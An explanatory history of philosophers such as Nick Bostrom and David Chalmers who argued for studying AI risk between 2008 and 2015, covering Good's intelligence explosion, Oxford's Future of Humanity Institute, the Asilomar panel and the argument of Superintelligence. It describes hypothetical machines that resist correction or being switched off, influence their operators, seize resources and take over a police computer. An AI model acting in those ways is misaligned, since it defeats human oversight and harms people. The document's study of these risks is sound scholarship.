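# Academic philosophers who took up AI risk advocacy, 2008–2015

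## AI risk before the philosophers: an idea outside the universities

Between 2008 and 2015, a handful of academic philosophers argued in papers, books and newspaper essays that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might cause a catastrophe for humanity, up to extinction, and that scholars should study this possibility, here called AI risk. The main figures were Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord at Oxford, Huw Price at Cambridge and David Chalmers at the Australian National University. Peter Singer and Derek Parfit, two of the most prominent moral philosophers of the time, supported them.

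Mathematicians, engineers and novelists had discussed AI risk for decades before these philosophers took it up. In 2008 the people who discussed it most were on internet mailing lists and at a small Californian non-profit, and there was little work on it in universities.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The argument behind most later discussion comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who presented it in talks in 1962 and 1963 and published it two years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only a few sentences for it:

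1. Suppose that people build an "ultraintelligent" machine, meaning one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity. So the ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can, and better ones than itself.
3. Those machines can do the same in their turn. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

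Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Most of the later worry about AI risk was about whether a machine would meet that condition.

Good's argument has gaps. It starts from a machine that nobody had built, and he gave little evidence that anybody could build one. He only guessed that if engineers ever built a machine of ordinary human ability, doubling the spending would probably produce an ultraintelligent one. The argument also doesn't show that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, as Good thought, because improvements can continue forever and still level off. Gains of a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on never add up to more than one. A reader made this point in a comment on *The Singularity* (2009), a post on the theoretical computer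 science blog Computational Complexity. Chalmers later wrote a formal version of the argument that makes such assumptions explicit.

Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Half seriously, he valued such a machine at a "megakeynes", a million times the value to the world of the economist John Maynard Keynes. He admitted that he did not know whether the value was positive or negative, because the human race might become redundant. He also found it curious that people so seldom raised the question of control outside science fiction.

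Good kept raising the subject. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about it, quotes a 1959 text in which he already gave utopia and the extermination of the human race as the two possible outcomes, and a 1970 text in which he called for an association to consider the implications. He hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. He also saw that cutting the power might fail, because a clever enough machine could influence who worked the switch. Philosophers hardly appear in the timeline, which also includes the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected machines to take control at some stage, and the novelist Samuel Butler, who in 1863 wanted every machine destroyed.

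The idea began in academia, since Good held an Oxford college affiliation and published in a technical series, but it did not catch on there. In the 1990s the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge brought it to a wider public as "the singularity". Writers have used that term in several senses, but here it means only an intelligence explosion.

### Superintelligence and existential risk

Later writers replaced Good's term "ultraintelligent" with "superintelligent". Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses the cleverest people at nearly everything, from creative work in science to wisdom and dealing with others. This breadth excludes a chess program that beats every grandmaster. It also excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but, as Bostrom pointed out, cannot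 hold a conversation. The definition leaves open whether a superintelligence is conscious and what it is made of, and Bostrom allowed for cultured brain tissue. In the debates of 2008 to 2015, the word nearly always meant a machine, as it does here.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) popularized the term and sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is a personal and endurable harm, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal. A conventional world war would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover. An event that left people alive but permanently unable to achieve much would qualify, even if nobody died.

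The Cambridge centre that Price co-founded in 2012 used the term "existential risk" more narrowly than Bostrom. Its website described such a risk as one that threatens the existence of the whole species. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the technology-ethics institute IEET, contrasts that wording with Bostrom's. The centre also concentrated on dangers from human technology.

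AI was one of many risks in Bostrom's 2002 catalogue. He listed possible causes of sudden extinction, ranked very tentatively by likelihood, and put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. In his example, somebody asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. This happens because the machine's makers gave it a goal and left out everything else they cared about.

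### Mailing lists and a small institute

Readers of Vinge and Good met on the internet. From 1991, the California-based Extropy Institute ran an email list for people who shared its version of transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to radically extend human lives and abilities. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian 2015), a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, describes the Extropians as a libertarian strain of the movement. Their list did much for the discussion of AI risk, though its members were largely keen on the technology. They hoped to end disease and death, perhaps by uploading minds into computers, and wanted superintelligence built because it would help.

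Bostrom joined the extropians mailing list in 1996, as a graduate student in London. Two years later, in *FAQ* (Bostrom 1998), he posted nearly the same definition of superintelligence to the list as the one in the published paper. Other members, according to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, included the economist Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marvin Minsky. Minsky was a founder of AI as a field, which is a reason to take the list seriously, though Khatchadourian calls the wider scene a "half-crazy Internet ecosystem".

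Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, was 20 when he set up the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. It was the nearest thing yet to the association Good had asked for thirty years before, but its declared mission at first was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI itself. The institute reworded its mission in 2007 to developing safe AI and fostering a community of researchers, and in 2010 it added the aim of improving humanity's odds of surviving future technology. These details come from *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology on the Timelines wiki that uses the name the institute took in 2013.

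The Singularity Institute thought the plausible danger was an indifferent AI, which might divert scarce resources that people need to live. It took care to distinguish this from films about robots that resent their masters, which it considered science fiction. By 2008 the institute's donors included the investor Peter Thiel, and it held a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, which began at Stanford University in 2006. At the end of 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson argued at length on a blog about how suddenly an AI might improve itself.

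A few academics worked on AI risk or near it. Bostrom had directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford since 2005, and in 2008 he and Milan Ćirković published an edited volume, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, to which Yudkowsky contributed. Hanson held a university post in economics. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen were writing about how to give machines moral competence, a neighbouring subject that does not require supposing a machine could end civilisation. In *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Wallach and Allen (2009) relayed news of the AI researchers' own deliberations on their blog.

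In 2002, Bostrom suggested several reasons why so few scholars studied the gravest risks: they came from technologies people had only begun to understand, the topic was unavoidably speculative and cut across disciplines, and people dislike thinking about depressing things. He complained that scholars had written more about the life of the dung fly. He offered no count, and he had an interest in the answer, but his point about disciplines is plausible, since philosophy departments had no obvious reason to hire someone who forecast technology and computer science departments had little use for someone who wrote about human extinction.

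Statements by AI researchers at the time show two further obstacles. The researchers encountered the idea of AI risk alongside immortality and science fiction, and the machines they worked with every day made it seem remote.

### The Asilomar panel, 2008–09

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scholarly society, commissioned a study of the long-term effects of AI on society. AAAI's president, the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The 25 members AAAI lists, including the chairs, were leading figures in AI research, among them Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Barbara Grosz and Margaret Boden. Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky was a member, nor were any of the other philosophers who would soon take up the subject. After some months of emails and calls, members of the panel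 met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast.

In The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), Horvitz explained that the society had acted because the profession would sooner or later have to respond to the "rising voice of the technorati" and to people very concerned about intelligent machines. He compared the technologists' ideas to the Rapture, the belief among some Christians that the faithful will be carried up to heaven. The panel's terms of reference named Good and Vinge. Members were to review the concern that people might lose control of computer-based intelligences, and to separate myth from reality in public anxieties about the long term.

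One of three subgroups took on that question, while the others dealt with shorter-term problems and with law and ethics. Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control in their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. The subgroup suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were and turning attention back to shorter-term challenges. Mitchell told the newspaper that the meeting had made him want to speak out more, especially about the vast amounts of personal data that computers were collecting.

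The choice of Asilomar recalled 1975, when molecular biologists met there to agree on rules for recombinant DNA. Horvitz and Selman limited the comparison. The biologists had faced an urgent problem and had recently halted some of their experiments, while AI was making steady progress that its scientists called somewhat disappointing.

The verdict is good evidence of what senior AI researchers thought in 2009, probably the best there is. It is much weaker as a reply to Good. The interim report is a few pages long and does not rebut any step in his argument. It mentions the rationale for scientists' "overall comfort" but does not explain it, and it records no vote.

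The panel was sceptical overall, but its members disagreed. David McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on control, told the Computational Complexity blogger that a singularity would definitely happen and might come within a couple of decades. The blogger's post does not record whether McAllester thought it dangerous. Members broadly agreed that researchers should look for better ways to verify the behaviour of complex systems. Some also wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion", a conceptual task of the kind philosophers are trained to do, and to work out how likely its different forms were.

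In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traced the much larger programme of that name to the panel, whose own report was brief. Selman changed his account of the mood among researchers. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel, he recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and had struck researchers as too alarmist, but reported that a good fraction of them had since shifted, chiefly because machine perception had begun to work. He did not credit philosophers with the change in the slides, and any argument that their reputations opened up the subject has to address this simpler explanation.

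### Who counts as an advocate

In this report, an advocate is someone with a university post in philosophy who argued publicly that AI risk deserved study. This definition excludes Yudkowsky, who had no university post, Hanson, whose post was in economics, and McAllester, whose field was computer science. It also excludes Wallach and Allen, who wrote about the moral conduct of machines rather than catastrophe.

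The test includes people who think disaster is unlikely but believe the stakes justify a research programme. Good reasoned similarly in 1970, when he wrote that even a small chance of an ultraintelligent machine arriving soon was worth considering because the repercussions, good or bad, would be enormous. Requiring a belief that disaster is likely would exclude people who did a lot to make the subject discussable.

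Bostrom meets the criterion, but his standing as a philosopher grew together with his concern about AI. He had been writing about superintelligence since 1997, the year he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. When the others took up AI risk, Chalmers was already known for his work on consciousness, Price for the philosophy of time, and Ord for his work on global poverty. These three should provide the clearest evidence of whether a respected scholar's interest can make others take a disreputable subject seriously, because they had earned their respect elsewhere and could lose some of it.

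## Nick Bostrom at Oxford: from the probability of doomsday to Superintelligence

Nick Bostrom took up AI risk as a student, before he had a reputation in philosophy to lose. He grew up in Helsingborg, Sweden. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he studied philosophy, mathematics, logic and AI at Gothenburg, then philosophy and physics at Stockholm. In 1996 he moved to London, where he studied astrophysics at King's College, wrote a master's thesis in computational neuroscience and began a doctorate in philosophy at the London School of Economics (LSE).

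### The Doomsday Argument

Bostrom's doctorate centred on the Doomsday Argument, which applies probability theory to a person's place in the order of human births to infer how long humanity will last. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of it in the 1980s, and the philosopher John Leslie developed it in several papers and a book.

Bostrom's *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* begins with two urns, one holding ten numbered balls and the other a million. If you draw a ball without knowing which urn it came from and get number 7, you almost certainly drew from the small urn, because that result is 100,000 times more likely there. The Doomsday Argument treats your birth as a draw of this kind. In the example Bostrom uses in *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument*, about 60 billion people have lived before you, and humanity will either die out within a century, after 200 billion births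 in all, or colonise the galaxy and reach 200 trillion. After considering nuclear war, meteorites and other ordinary threats, you put the chance of early extinction at 5 per cent. But if you are equally likely to be any of the people who ever live, a birth rank of 60 billion is a thousand times more probable under early extinction. Multiplying odds of 5 to 95 by a thousand gives about 53 to 1, which raises your estimate from 5 to 98 per cent.

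Most people feel sure that the doomsday argument is a trick, but Bostrom warned that their refutations tend to contradict one another. The argument's key assumption is that you should reason as if you were a random sample from everyone who ever lives. Bostrom saw several ways around it. Our descendants might change so much that they no longer belong in the same group as us. If the universe contains many other civilisations and the sample includes all intelligent beings, a second shift in probability exactly cancels the one the argument produces. On his website, Bostrom now calls the argument inconclusive, "although not for any trivial reason".

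Bostrom defended the doomsday argument on the extropians mailing list in 1997, writing from his LSE address to answer objections in a message headed *The Doomsday argument*, and again in the journal *Mind* in 1999. Khatchadourian reports that the work baffled Bostrom's advisers, who respected him but rarely agreed with his conclusions and mostly left him alone. The American philosopher Robert Nozick chose the dissertation for a series of outstanding dissertations.

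The Doomsday Argument raises whatever estimate of the probability of extinction a person starts with, but it does not predict how humanity will end. Anybody who takes it seriously therefore has a reason to find out what the threats are and reduce them. The primer's list of threats includes biological warfare, runaway global warming and self-replicating nanomachines, but not AI, although Bostrom had already written about superintelligence.

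### Transhumanism and the forecast of 1998

Bostrom's interest in AI came from transhumanism. Daniel Hill, a friend from his London years, told Khatchadourian that Bostrom's interest in science grew out of a wish to live forever. Like the other extropians, Bostrom wanted superintelligence built. The World Transhumanist Association, which he founded with the philosopher David Pearce, was less libertarian and more academic than the Extropy Institute. He edited the Journal of Evolution and Technology in 1997 and 1998. The journal published his 2002 paper on existential risks, so the paper's publication there is little evidence that other philosophers accepted the subject.

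In the 1998 paper that defined superintelligence, Bostrom tried to estimate when it might arrive, starting with the brain's processing power. A brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with some 5,000 connections each, and each connection carries about 100 signals a second, at perhaps 5 bits per signal, which gives roughly 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. The roboticist Hans Moravec had reached a much lower figure, 10<sup>14</sup>, by estimating the computing needed to do the retina's job and scaling up to the whole brain. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations a second. If speeds kept doubling every 12 to 18 months, computers would reach Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024.

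Software was harder to forecast. Bostrom expected researchers to develop it by imitating how the brain learns, and made what he called a "wild guess" that neuroscientists would understand this well enough by about 2012.

The hardware forecast held up. Bostrom noted in a postscript that an IBM machine had passed Moravec's figure by 2005, but that general AI had seen no dramatic breakthrough. Computing power alone was plainly not enough. In March 2008 he added that he had meant only to outline the case for superintelligence by 2033, and that all things considered he put the chance below 50 per cent. He was right to favour networks that learn over systems that people fill with facts by hand, but wrong to doubt that backpropagation, the standard method for training such networks, would work on large ones.

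The end of the paper matters more for AI risk than the dates do. Bostrom argued that every step towards superintelligence would bring commercial and military benefits, and that development had no natural stopping point. He thought people would build superior machines if they found a way to guarantee that the machines would never harm them, and would probably build them even without that guarantee. He gave the danger only a paragraph, and observed that some people might not mind if machines gradually replaced humans.

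In *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (2000), Bostrom wrote that AI raised profound issues that philosophers "ought to start thinking about". The journal *Futures* published the paper in 2003 with five commentaries. In his reply to them, *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, he again argued that there was a substantial probability that machines would outsmart people within 50 years, that the consequences would be immense, and that the scenario therefore deserved serious attention. One of the commentators, Ellen Jenkins, agreed with that conclusion but objected to other parts of his case.

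### The shovel and the bulldozer

Bostrom had little interest in conventional philosophy because he expected superintelligent minds to make human philosophy obsolete. He explained this to Khatchadourian by comparing philosophers to generations of people digging a subway line with little shovels, and superintelligent minds to a giant bulldozer. If the diggers know that the bulldozer will arrive tomorrow, it makes little sense for them to spend today digging. They might do better to put up a signpost so that the bulldozer starts in the right place.

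The comparison depends on the bulldozer coming fairly soon and on people being able to steer it. Given Bostrom's 2008 estimate, "tomorrow" has to mean something like "this century", which is still soon compared with how long philosophy has been going on. The comparison also gives someone who expects no catastrophe a reason to work on AI, because a bulldozer that starts in the right place will finish the tunnel. Bostrom also had a moral reason, based on the enormous number of people who might live in the future.

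### James Martin's gift

After two years as a lecturer at Yale, Bostrom held a British Academy postdoctoral fellowship at Oxford from 2003 to 2005. In 2005 James Martin, who had made a fortune in information technology, gave the university money for research on the problems of the 21st century.

Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, a book about people who try to prevent global disasters, pieces together how some of Martin's gift reached Bostrom. Martin had already produced a documentary in which Bostrom appeared. Julian Savulescu, an Oxford philosopher interested in human enhancement, told Bostrom that Martin was planning a gift, and Bostrom made his case to the university's development office. Colleagues also describe a dinner at which Bostrom captivated Martin with talk of existential risk and transhumanism. Bostrom remembers no single turning point, and Martin died in 2013.

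The gift came to more than £70 million and was the largest that Oxford had ever received, according to Ough and the Oxford Martin School's profile of the donor, *Dr James Martin*. Martin hoped for solutions to problems "which could threaten the future of humanity itself", according to *New Oxford research centre to tackle the world's greatest problems*, an announcement from CORDIS, the European Union's research information service. This purpose suited Bostrom well. He obtained a small share of the gift, $1,632,000, for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), enough to employ three researchers besides himself for an initial three years.

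Anders Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, finds it surprising that the institute ever started, since academic funders like work that has prestige, a track record and a home in some discipline, and FHI had none of these. Sandberg, a neuroscientist and former extropian, was one of Bostrom's first hires, and he warns that his history is not unbiased. But FHI's finances support him on this point, since until 2016 about 60 per cent of its money came from the school founded by Martin, a wealthy futurist. Martin kept the institute going for its first decade, and his interest in the future of humanity owed nothing to Bostrom's fame, because Bostrom had little in 2005.

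Bostrom had good connections at Oxford. In FHI's first years he and Sandberg lodged in Derek Parfit's house, where Bostrom collected the rent from the other lodgers. When Parfit later supported work on AI risk, he already knew Bostrom personally.

### From human enhancement to AI

FHI's first large project, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008, was on the ethics of human enhancement rather than AI risk. Human enhancement is the use of drugs, genetics or devices to make healthy people cleverer or longer-lived. It was a transhumanist interest that other philosophers recognised as philosophy. In 2006, for example, Bostrom and Toby Ord published a paper in the leading journal Ethics that proposed a test for people who object to raising human intelligence. Under this test, those who would not prefer to lower it must explain why the present level is best.

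The staff felt they had to write papers that other academics would recognise, and they sometimes took on less relevant topics for the funding. Between November 2005 and July 2007 they produced 40 journal papers. They were also working on global catastrophes, and invited Yudkowsky to speak at a 2008 conference on the subject, where AI was one of several topics.

In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risks, with chapters on bioengineering, nanotechnology and other dangers. The AI chapter kept growing, and several of the other problems came to seem less compelling to him. He eventually pasted the AI chapter into a new file, which became *Superintelligence*. Sandberg recalls that the risks from self-improving AI turned out to be "much deeper and wider than initially expected". Around 2010 FHI wound down most of its work on enhancement. The public was still interested, but the staff thought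 enhancement would matter little over the coming years compared with AI and global catastrophes.

Ough connects the change with the progress of machine learning in the early 2010s. That progress must have encouraged FHI, but it came a little too late to have started the change. Bostrom was working on the book in 2009, and participants at FHI's first AI conference, in January 2011, already had an early manuscript. One of the speakers there was Demis Hassabis, whose company DeepMind was new. The deep-learning systems that surprised researchers mostly arrived after the conference.

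FHI then hired two researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, to work on technical AI safety. Bostrom published parts of his argument in journals in 2012. In September 2013, FHI hosted a conference on the philosophy of AI, where Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, gave the keynote. By the time *Superintelligence* came out, Bostrom had been trying out its ideas on academic audiences for more than three years.

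### The argument of Superintelligence

Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in 2014. Khatchadourian thought Bostrom's achievement was to apply the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy body of ideas from the margins of academia, though he did not consider the book deeply original. Its central argument consists of five claims, each building on the ones before it.

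1. People can build a superintelligence and probably will. In an essay from the autumn of that year, *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014), Bostrom called human-level machine intelligence very likely, provided that science keeps progressing and no other disaster comes first. He expected superintelligence shortly afterwards. Behind this is his conjecture that, unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could give them.
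2. It may arrive suddenly. Good's intelligence explosion is one way this could happen. In another, researchers spend decades building a machine as clever as a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then a "village idiot", and find that genius is only a small step further, because the brains of a dull person and a brilliant one are almost identical.
3. Its goals need not be ours. Bostrom treats intelligence as skill in reaching goals, and nearly any level of skill can go with nearly any goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. A machine need not have human emotions or a social sense, and he expects it to be flexible about its methods but rigid about its ultimate aim.
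4. Most goals give it reasons to acquire resources. Raw materials, better technology and protection from being switched off are useful for almost any purpose, including harmless ones. In an example Bostrom had used since 2003, a machine with the job of making paperclips turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories.
5. So people have to solve the problem of control beforehand. A superintelligence with the wrong goal would have reason to resist correction, and there might be no second attempt. Bostrom fears that learning to control such a machine will take longer than learning to build one.

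Bostrom opens the book with an unfinished fable about this last claim. Some sparrows decide to raise an owl to protect and advise them. They think finding an owl's egg will be so difficult that they put off working out how to tame an owl until they have one.

The behaviour Bostrom worries about had a small precedent. In 1981 a program called Eurisko played ten thousand rounds of a naval war game against itself and settled on a fleet of thousands of tiny, immobile ships, most of them expendable. It won a national tournament against human players, who had the rules changed. The next year it won again by sinking its own damaged ships. Neither the program nor the game placed any value on sailors' lives. Bostrom asks what would happen if a far more capable machine pursued its goals in the same way in the real world.

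Bostrom was not convinced that a machine built only to answer questions would be safer, because it may have to act to find an answer. He imagined someone asking whether a DeLorean, the car from the film Back to the Future, could be turned into a time machine. To test its hypotheses, the machine might take over a police computer and impound a car.

A reader who gives each of the five claims an 80 per cent chance, assuming that the earlier ones are true, should give all five together only about 33 per cent. That would still be an alarming probability of human extinction, so Bostrom does not need his readers to be sure of any of the claims. He himself writes that many of the book's points "are probably wrong", and adds in an endnote that he doesn't know which.

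### How fast?

The claim that superintelligence may arrive suddenly is the least secure of the five, and the argument depends heavily on it. If machines improve slowly, people can watch the early ones misbehave and correct their mistakes, so there is less need to solve the control problem in advance.

Khatchadourian questioned whether an intelligence explosion could happen. He pointed out that better software might not be enough, because intelligence may also need knowledge, which people acquire slowly through experience. A program that rewrote itself thoroughly might also break down. He wrote in 2015 that no programmer had created code that could substantially improve itself.

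The best reply combines two of Bostrom's arguments. In his story of the mouse, the chimpanzee and the village idiot, human engineers do all the work, so the machine doesn't have to rewrite itself. The surprise comes from how little separates ordinary people from geniuses. The second argument, from his 1998 paper, is that machines can copy skills, which answers the worry about experience. A human expert's student has to start almost from the beginning, but once one machine has gone through the slow process of learning, others can take over everything it has learned by copying its program or the strengths of its connections.

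This reply works well for knowledge that some machine already has, but less well for knowledge that nobody has yet, because experiments in chemistry or medicine take time however clever the experimenter is. Bostrom also assumes that the methods that bring a machine up to the village idiot's level will take it past the genius's just as easily. The reply therefore shows that a sudden arrival is plausible, but not that it is likely.

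Bostrom may only need to show that superintelligence could plausibly arrive soon. David McAllester, a member of the Asilomar panel, told Khatchadourian that being 99 per cent certain of fifty safe years felt like hubris. Anyone who agrees has a reason to begin work on control now, even if a later arrival seems more likely.

### Readers, interviews and talks, 2012–2015

Journalists had noticed Bostrom before *Superintelligence*. Ross Andersen interviewed him about human extinction for The Atlantic in 2012 and wrote a long article about FHI, *Omens*, for the magazine Aeon in February 2013.

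*Superintelligence* brought him a far larger audience. It became a New York Times best-seller even though The Telegraph called it "a damn hard read". Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter, saying that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bill Gates also recommended it, and Sam Altman, the new head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. Khatchadourian thought that recent advances in AI might have helped, because everyday technology had begun to look intelligent. FHI's income rose substantially, and its researchers received $1.8 million in the first round of grants from the Future of Life Institute, a new organisation that worked on existential risk.

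Many AI researchers were unimpressed. Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex", and Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford found it ridiculous to discuss such things when AI was "eons away". Yet Etzioni conceded that the field would one day have to face profound philosophical questions, and thought that much of the disagreement was about timescales. Russell answered this kind of objection with the example of Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark in the newspaper the next day and thought of the nuclear chain reaction while out walking. The example shows that a great expert's confident view can be outdated within a day, though it doesn't show that the sceptics were wrong about AI.

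Bostrom did not claim to know the timescale, and in his 2014 essay he complained that some reviewers had misread him on this point. The median estimate in his poll of AI researchers was a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2050. Khatchadourian called such surveys unscientific, and Bostrom concluded only that it was not ridiculous to take seriously the possibility of human-level AI within the lifetime of people already alive.

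In March 2015 Bostrom gave a TED talk, *What Happens When Our Computers Get Smarter Than We Are?* He said that people should not count on keeping a superintelligence locked up forever, and that it would have to share human values to be safe.

Bostrom adjusted his message to his listeners. Speaking to AI researchers at the Royal Society in London that year, he avoided existential risk and began by saying that it would be tragic if machine intelligence never reached its full capacity. A member of the audience objected that people cannot even control computer worms and would have to work with a future AI rather than contain it. Bostrom replied that he was a little frustrated, because some people thought the problem was hopeless and others thought it would solve itself, and both views implied that nobody had to make any effort now.

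The reassurance about machine intelligence was sincere. Bostrom wears an anklet with the contact details of Alcor, a company that will freeze his body when he dies, in the hope that future technology can revive him or upload his mind. He told Khatchadourian that he talked more about the dangers of AI than its benefits because there was more to say about them and describing the pitfalls might help people avoid them. He had mixed feelings about the growing interest in nearer problems such as privacy and unemployment. He thought this interest might build ties with other researchers but feared it would "swallow up the concerns for the longer term".

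On 7 October 2015 Bostrom spoke at the United Nations in New York. Sandberg describes this as an invitation to address the 70th General Assembly on international security and AI, while Ough calls it a briefing to a committee on the dangers of future technologies. Bostrom's ideas were much the same as when he was on the extropians mailing list eighteen years earlier.

### Bostrom's work since 2024

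FHI closed in April 2024, and Bostrom now runs a non-profit called the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. On his website he writes that the birth of superintelligence is "presumably not very far off", a much bolder forecast than the one he added to his paper in 2008. He thinks people could have used the years after *Superintelligence* to prepare, but "mostly spent the time on the couch munching potato chips". Although there is now some alarm, he doubts whether they can prepare in time.

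His recent work is more about what should happen if people avoid disaster than about how to prevent it. In *Deep Utopia* (2024) he supposes that technology has solved humanity's problems and asks what people would then do with their lives. He compares them to a greyhound that catches the mechanical lure. With Carl Shulman, a former FHI colleague, he has written about AIs that might have moral status and political rights, and he considers it urgent to work out terms on which people and such AIs could live together. A more speculative paper from 2024, *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, raises the possibility that powerful beings elsewhere in the cosmos have norms that the people who build AI ought to take into account.

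He has also written about when to build superintelligence and who should pay for it. A copy of his publications page on Longterm Wiki lists two working papers, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (artificial general intelligence). A reader shared the timing paper on the forum LessWrong in February 2026.

Bostrom complains that people who have read only part of his work take him for a "gung-ho transhumanist", an opponent of AI, or a fanatic who would accept any policy that might reduce existential risk. He writes that his actual views are more tentative than that, and have become more so as he has "mellowed with age".

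## David Chalmers at the Australian National University: from consciousness to the singularity

David Chalmers, unlike Bostrom, had made his name with his work on consciousness before he wrote at length about superintelligence. Scientists can hope to explain what a brain does, such as telling red from green or steering an arm, but Chalmers argued that these explanations leave out why this activity comes with experience. He calls this the hard problem of consciousness. His book *The Conscious Mind* came out in 1996, and two years later he and Andy Clark argued that a person's surroundings can form part of the mind. When he gave an interview for Singularity Weblog's *Philosopher David Chalmers*, he was Distinguished Professor of Philosophy at the Australian National University (ANU) and directed a research centre on consciousness there.

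Chalmers had been thinking about an intelligence explosion since the early 1990s, when he was a graduate student in Douglas Hofstadter's AI laboratory at Indiana University. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), he remembers feeling that he had thought of the idea himself, though he supposes he got it from others, perhaps from a book by Hans Moravec. In 1996 he argued that one was possible in a discussion on Australian television with the AI researchers Rod Brooks and Doug Lenat. A year later he came across the word "singularity" on Eliezer Yudkowsky's website.

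Chalmers developed these ideas when the Singularity Summit, a conference run outside the universities, invited him to speak in New York in 2009. He then gave talks at Oxford, New York University, ANU, the US military academy at West Point and several other places. In 2010 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published the resulting paper, *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (Chalmers 2010).

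### His reasons

Chalmers had a practical reason for taking up the subject, because he thought a singularity would be one of the most important events in the planet's history. It might bring cures for all known diseases and an end to poverty, or an arms race of warring machines and the end of the human race. He argued that even a small chance of such an event justifies thinking about what form it might take and whether people can influence it for the better.

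He was also interested in the philosophy for its own sake. Asking whether machines could become far more intelligent than people, and whether that would be good, requires thinking about what intelligence and value are. Much of the paper is about uploading minds into computers. Chalmers saw four possible futures for people in a world with superintelligent machines: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. He preferred integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves, probably by eventually giving up their biological brains. Whether a person could survive that is a version of an old problem about personal identity, on which Derek Parfit had written one of the best-known books. Chalmers judged it safest to replace the brain gradually. He hoped that later beings might reconstruct those who die too early from records, and joked that he was writing about the singularity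 so that somebody would bring him back "if only to prove me wrong".

Few academics had shown any interest. Chalmers listed some exceptions, including Bostrom, Robin Hanson and his old teacher Hofstadter, who had organised symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana in 1999 and Stanford in 2000. He guessed that the idea's speculative flavour had put the others off, and called their resistance "a shame". He did not claim that the main themes were original. He wanted to treat them more rigorously than writers on the internet had, and to bring them to philosophers and scientists who might have something to add. He wrote the argument out as premises and a conclusion, so that anybody who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false.

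### From AI to AI++

Chalmers uses "AI" in a narrow sense, for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument then runs:

1. Barring defeaters, people will build AI before long.
2. Barring defeaters, AI+ will follow soon after AI.
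3. Barring defeaters, AI++ will follow soon after AI+.
4. So, barring defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the conclusion is that superintelligence will arrive within a few centuries. Chalmers chose these spans to be cautious. Good had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Vernor Vinge had expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. Yudkowsky had predicted a singularity by 2021 in an early essay that he later disowned.

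A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Chalmers divided defeaters into unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy, and failures of motivation, such as a ban or a lack of interest. He deliberately excluded some obstacles from the definition. If no mind could be much cleverer than a human one, for example, the third premise would be false, but this would not count as a defeater. If defeaters included anything that prevents superintelligence, the conclusion would amount to little more than the claim that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it.

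Chalmers thought that the most likely defeaters were motivational, since people might see a singularity coming and decide against it. When he raised this possibility with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the American government would probably not try to prevent AI+, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

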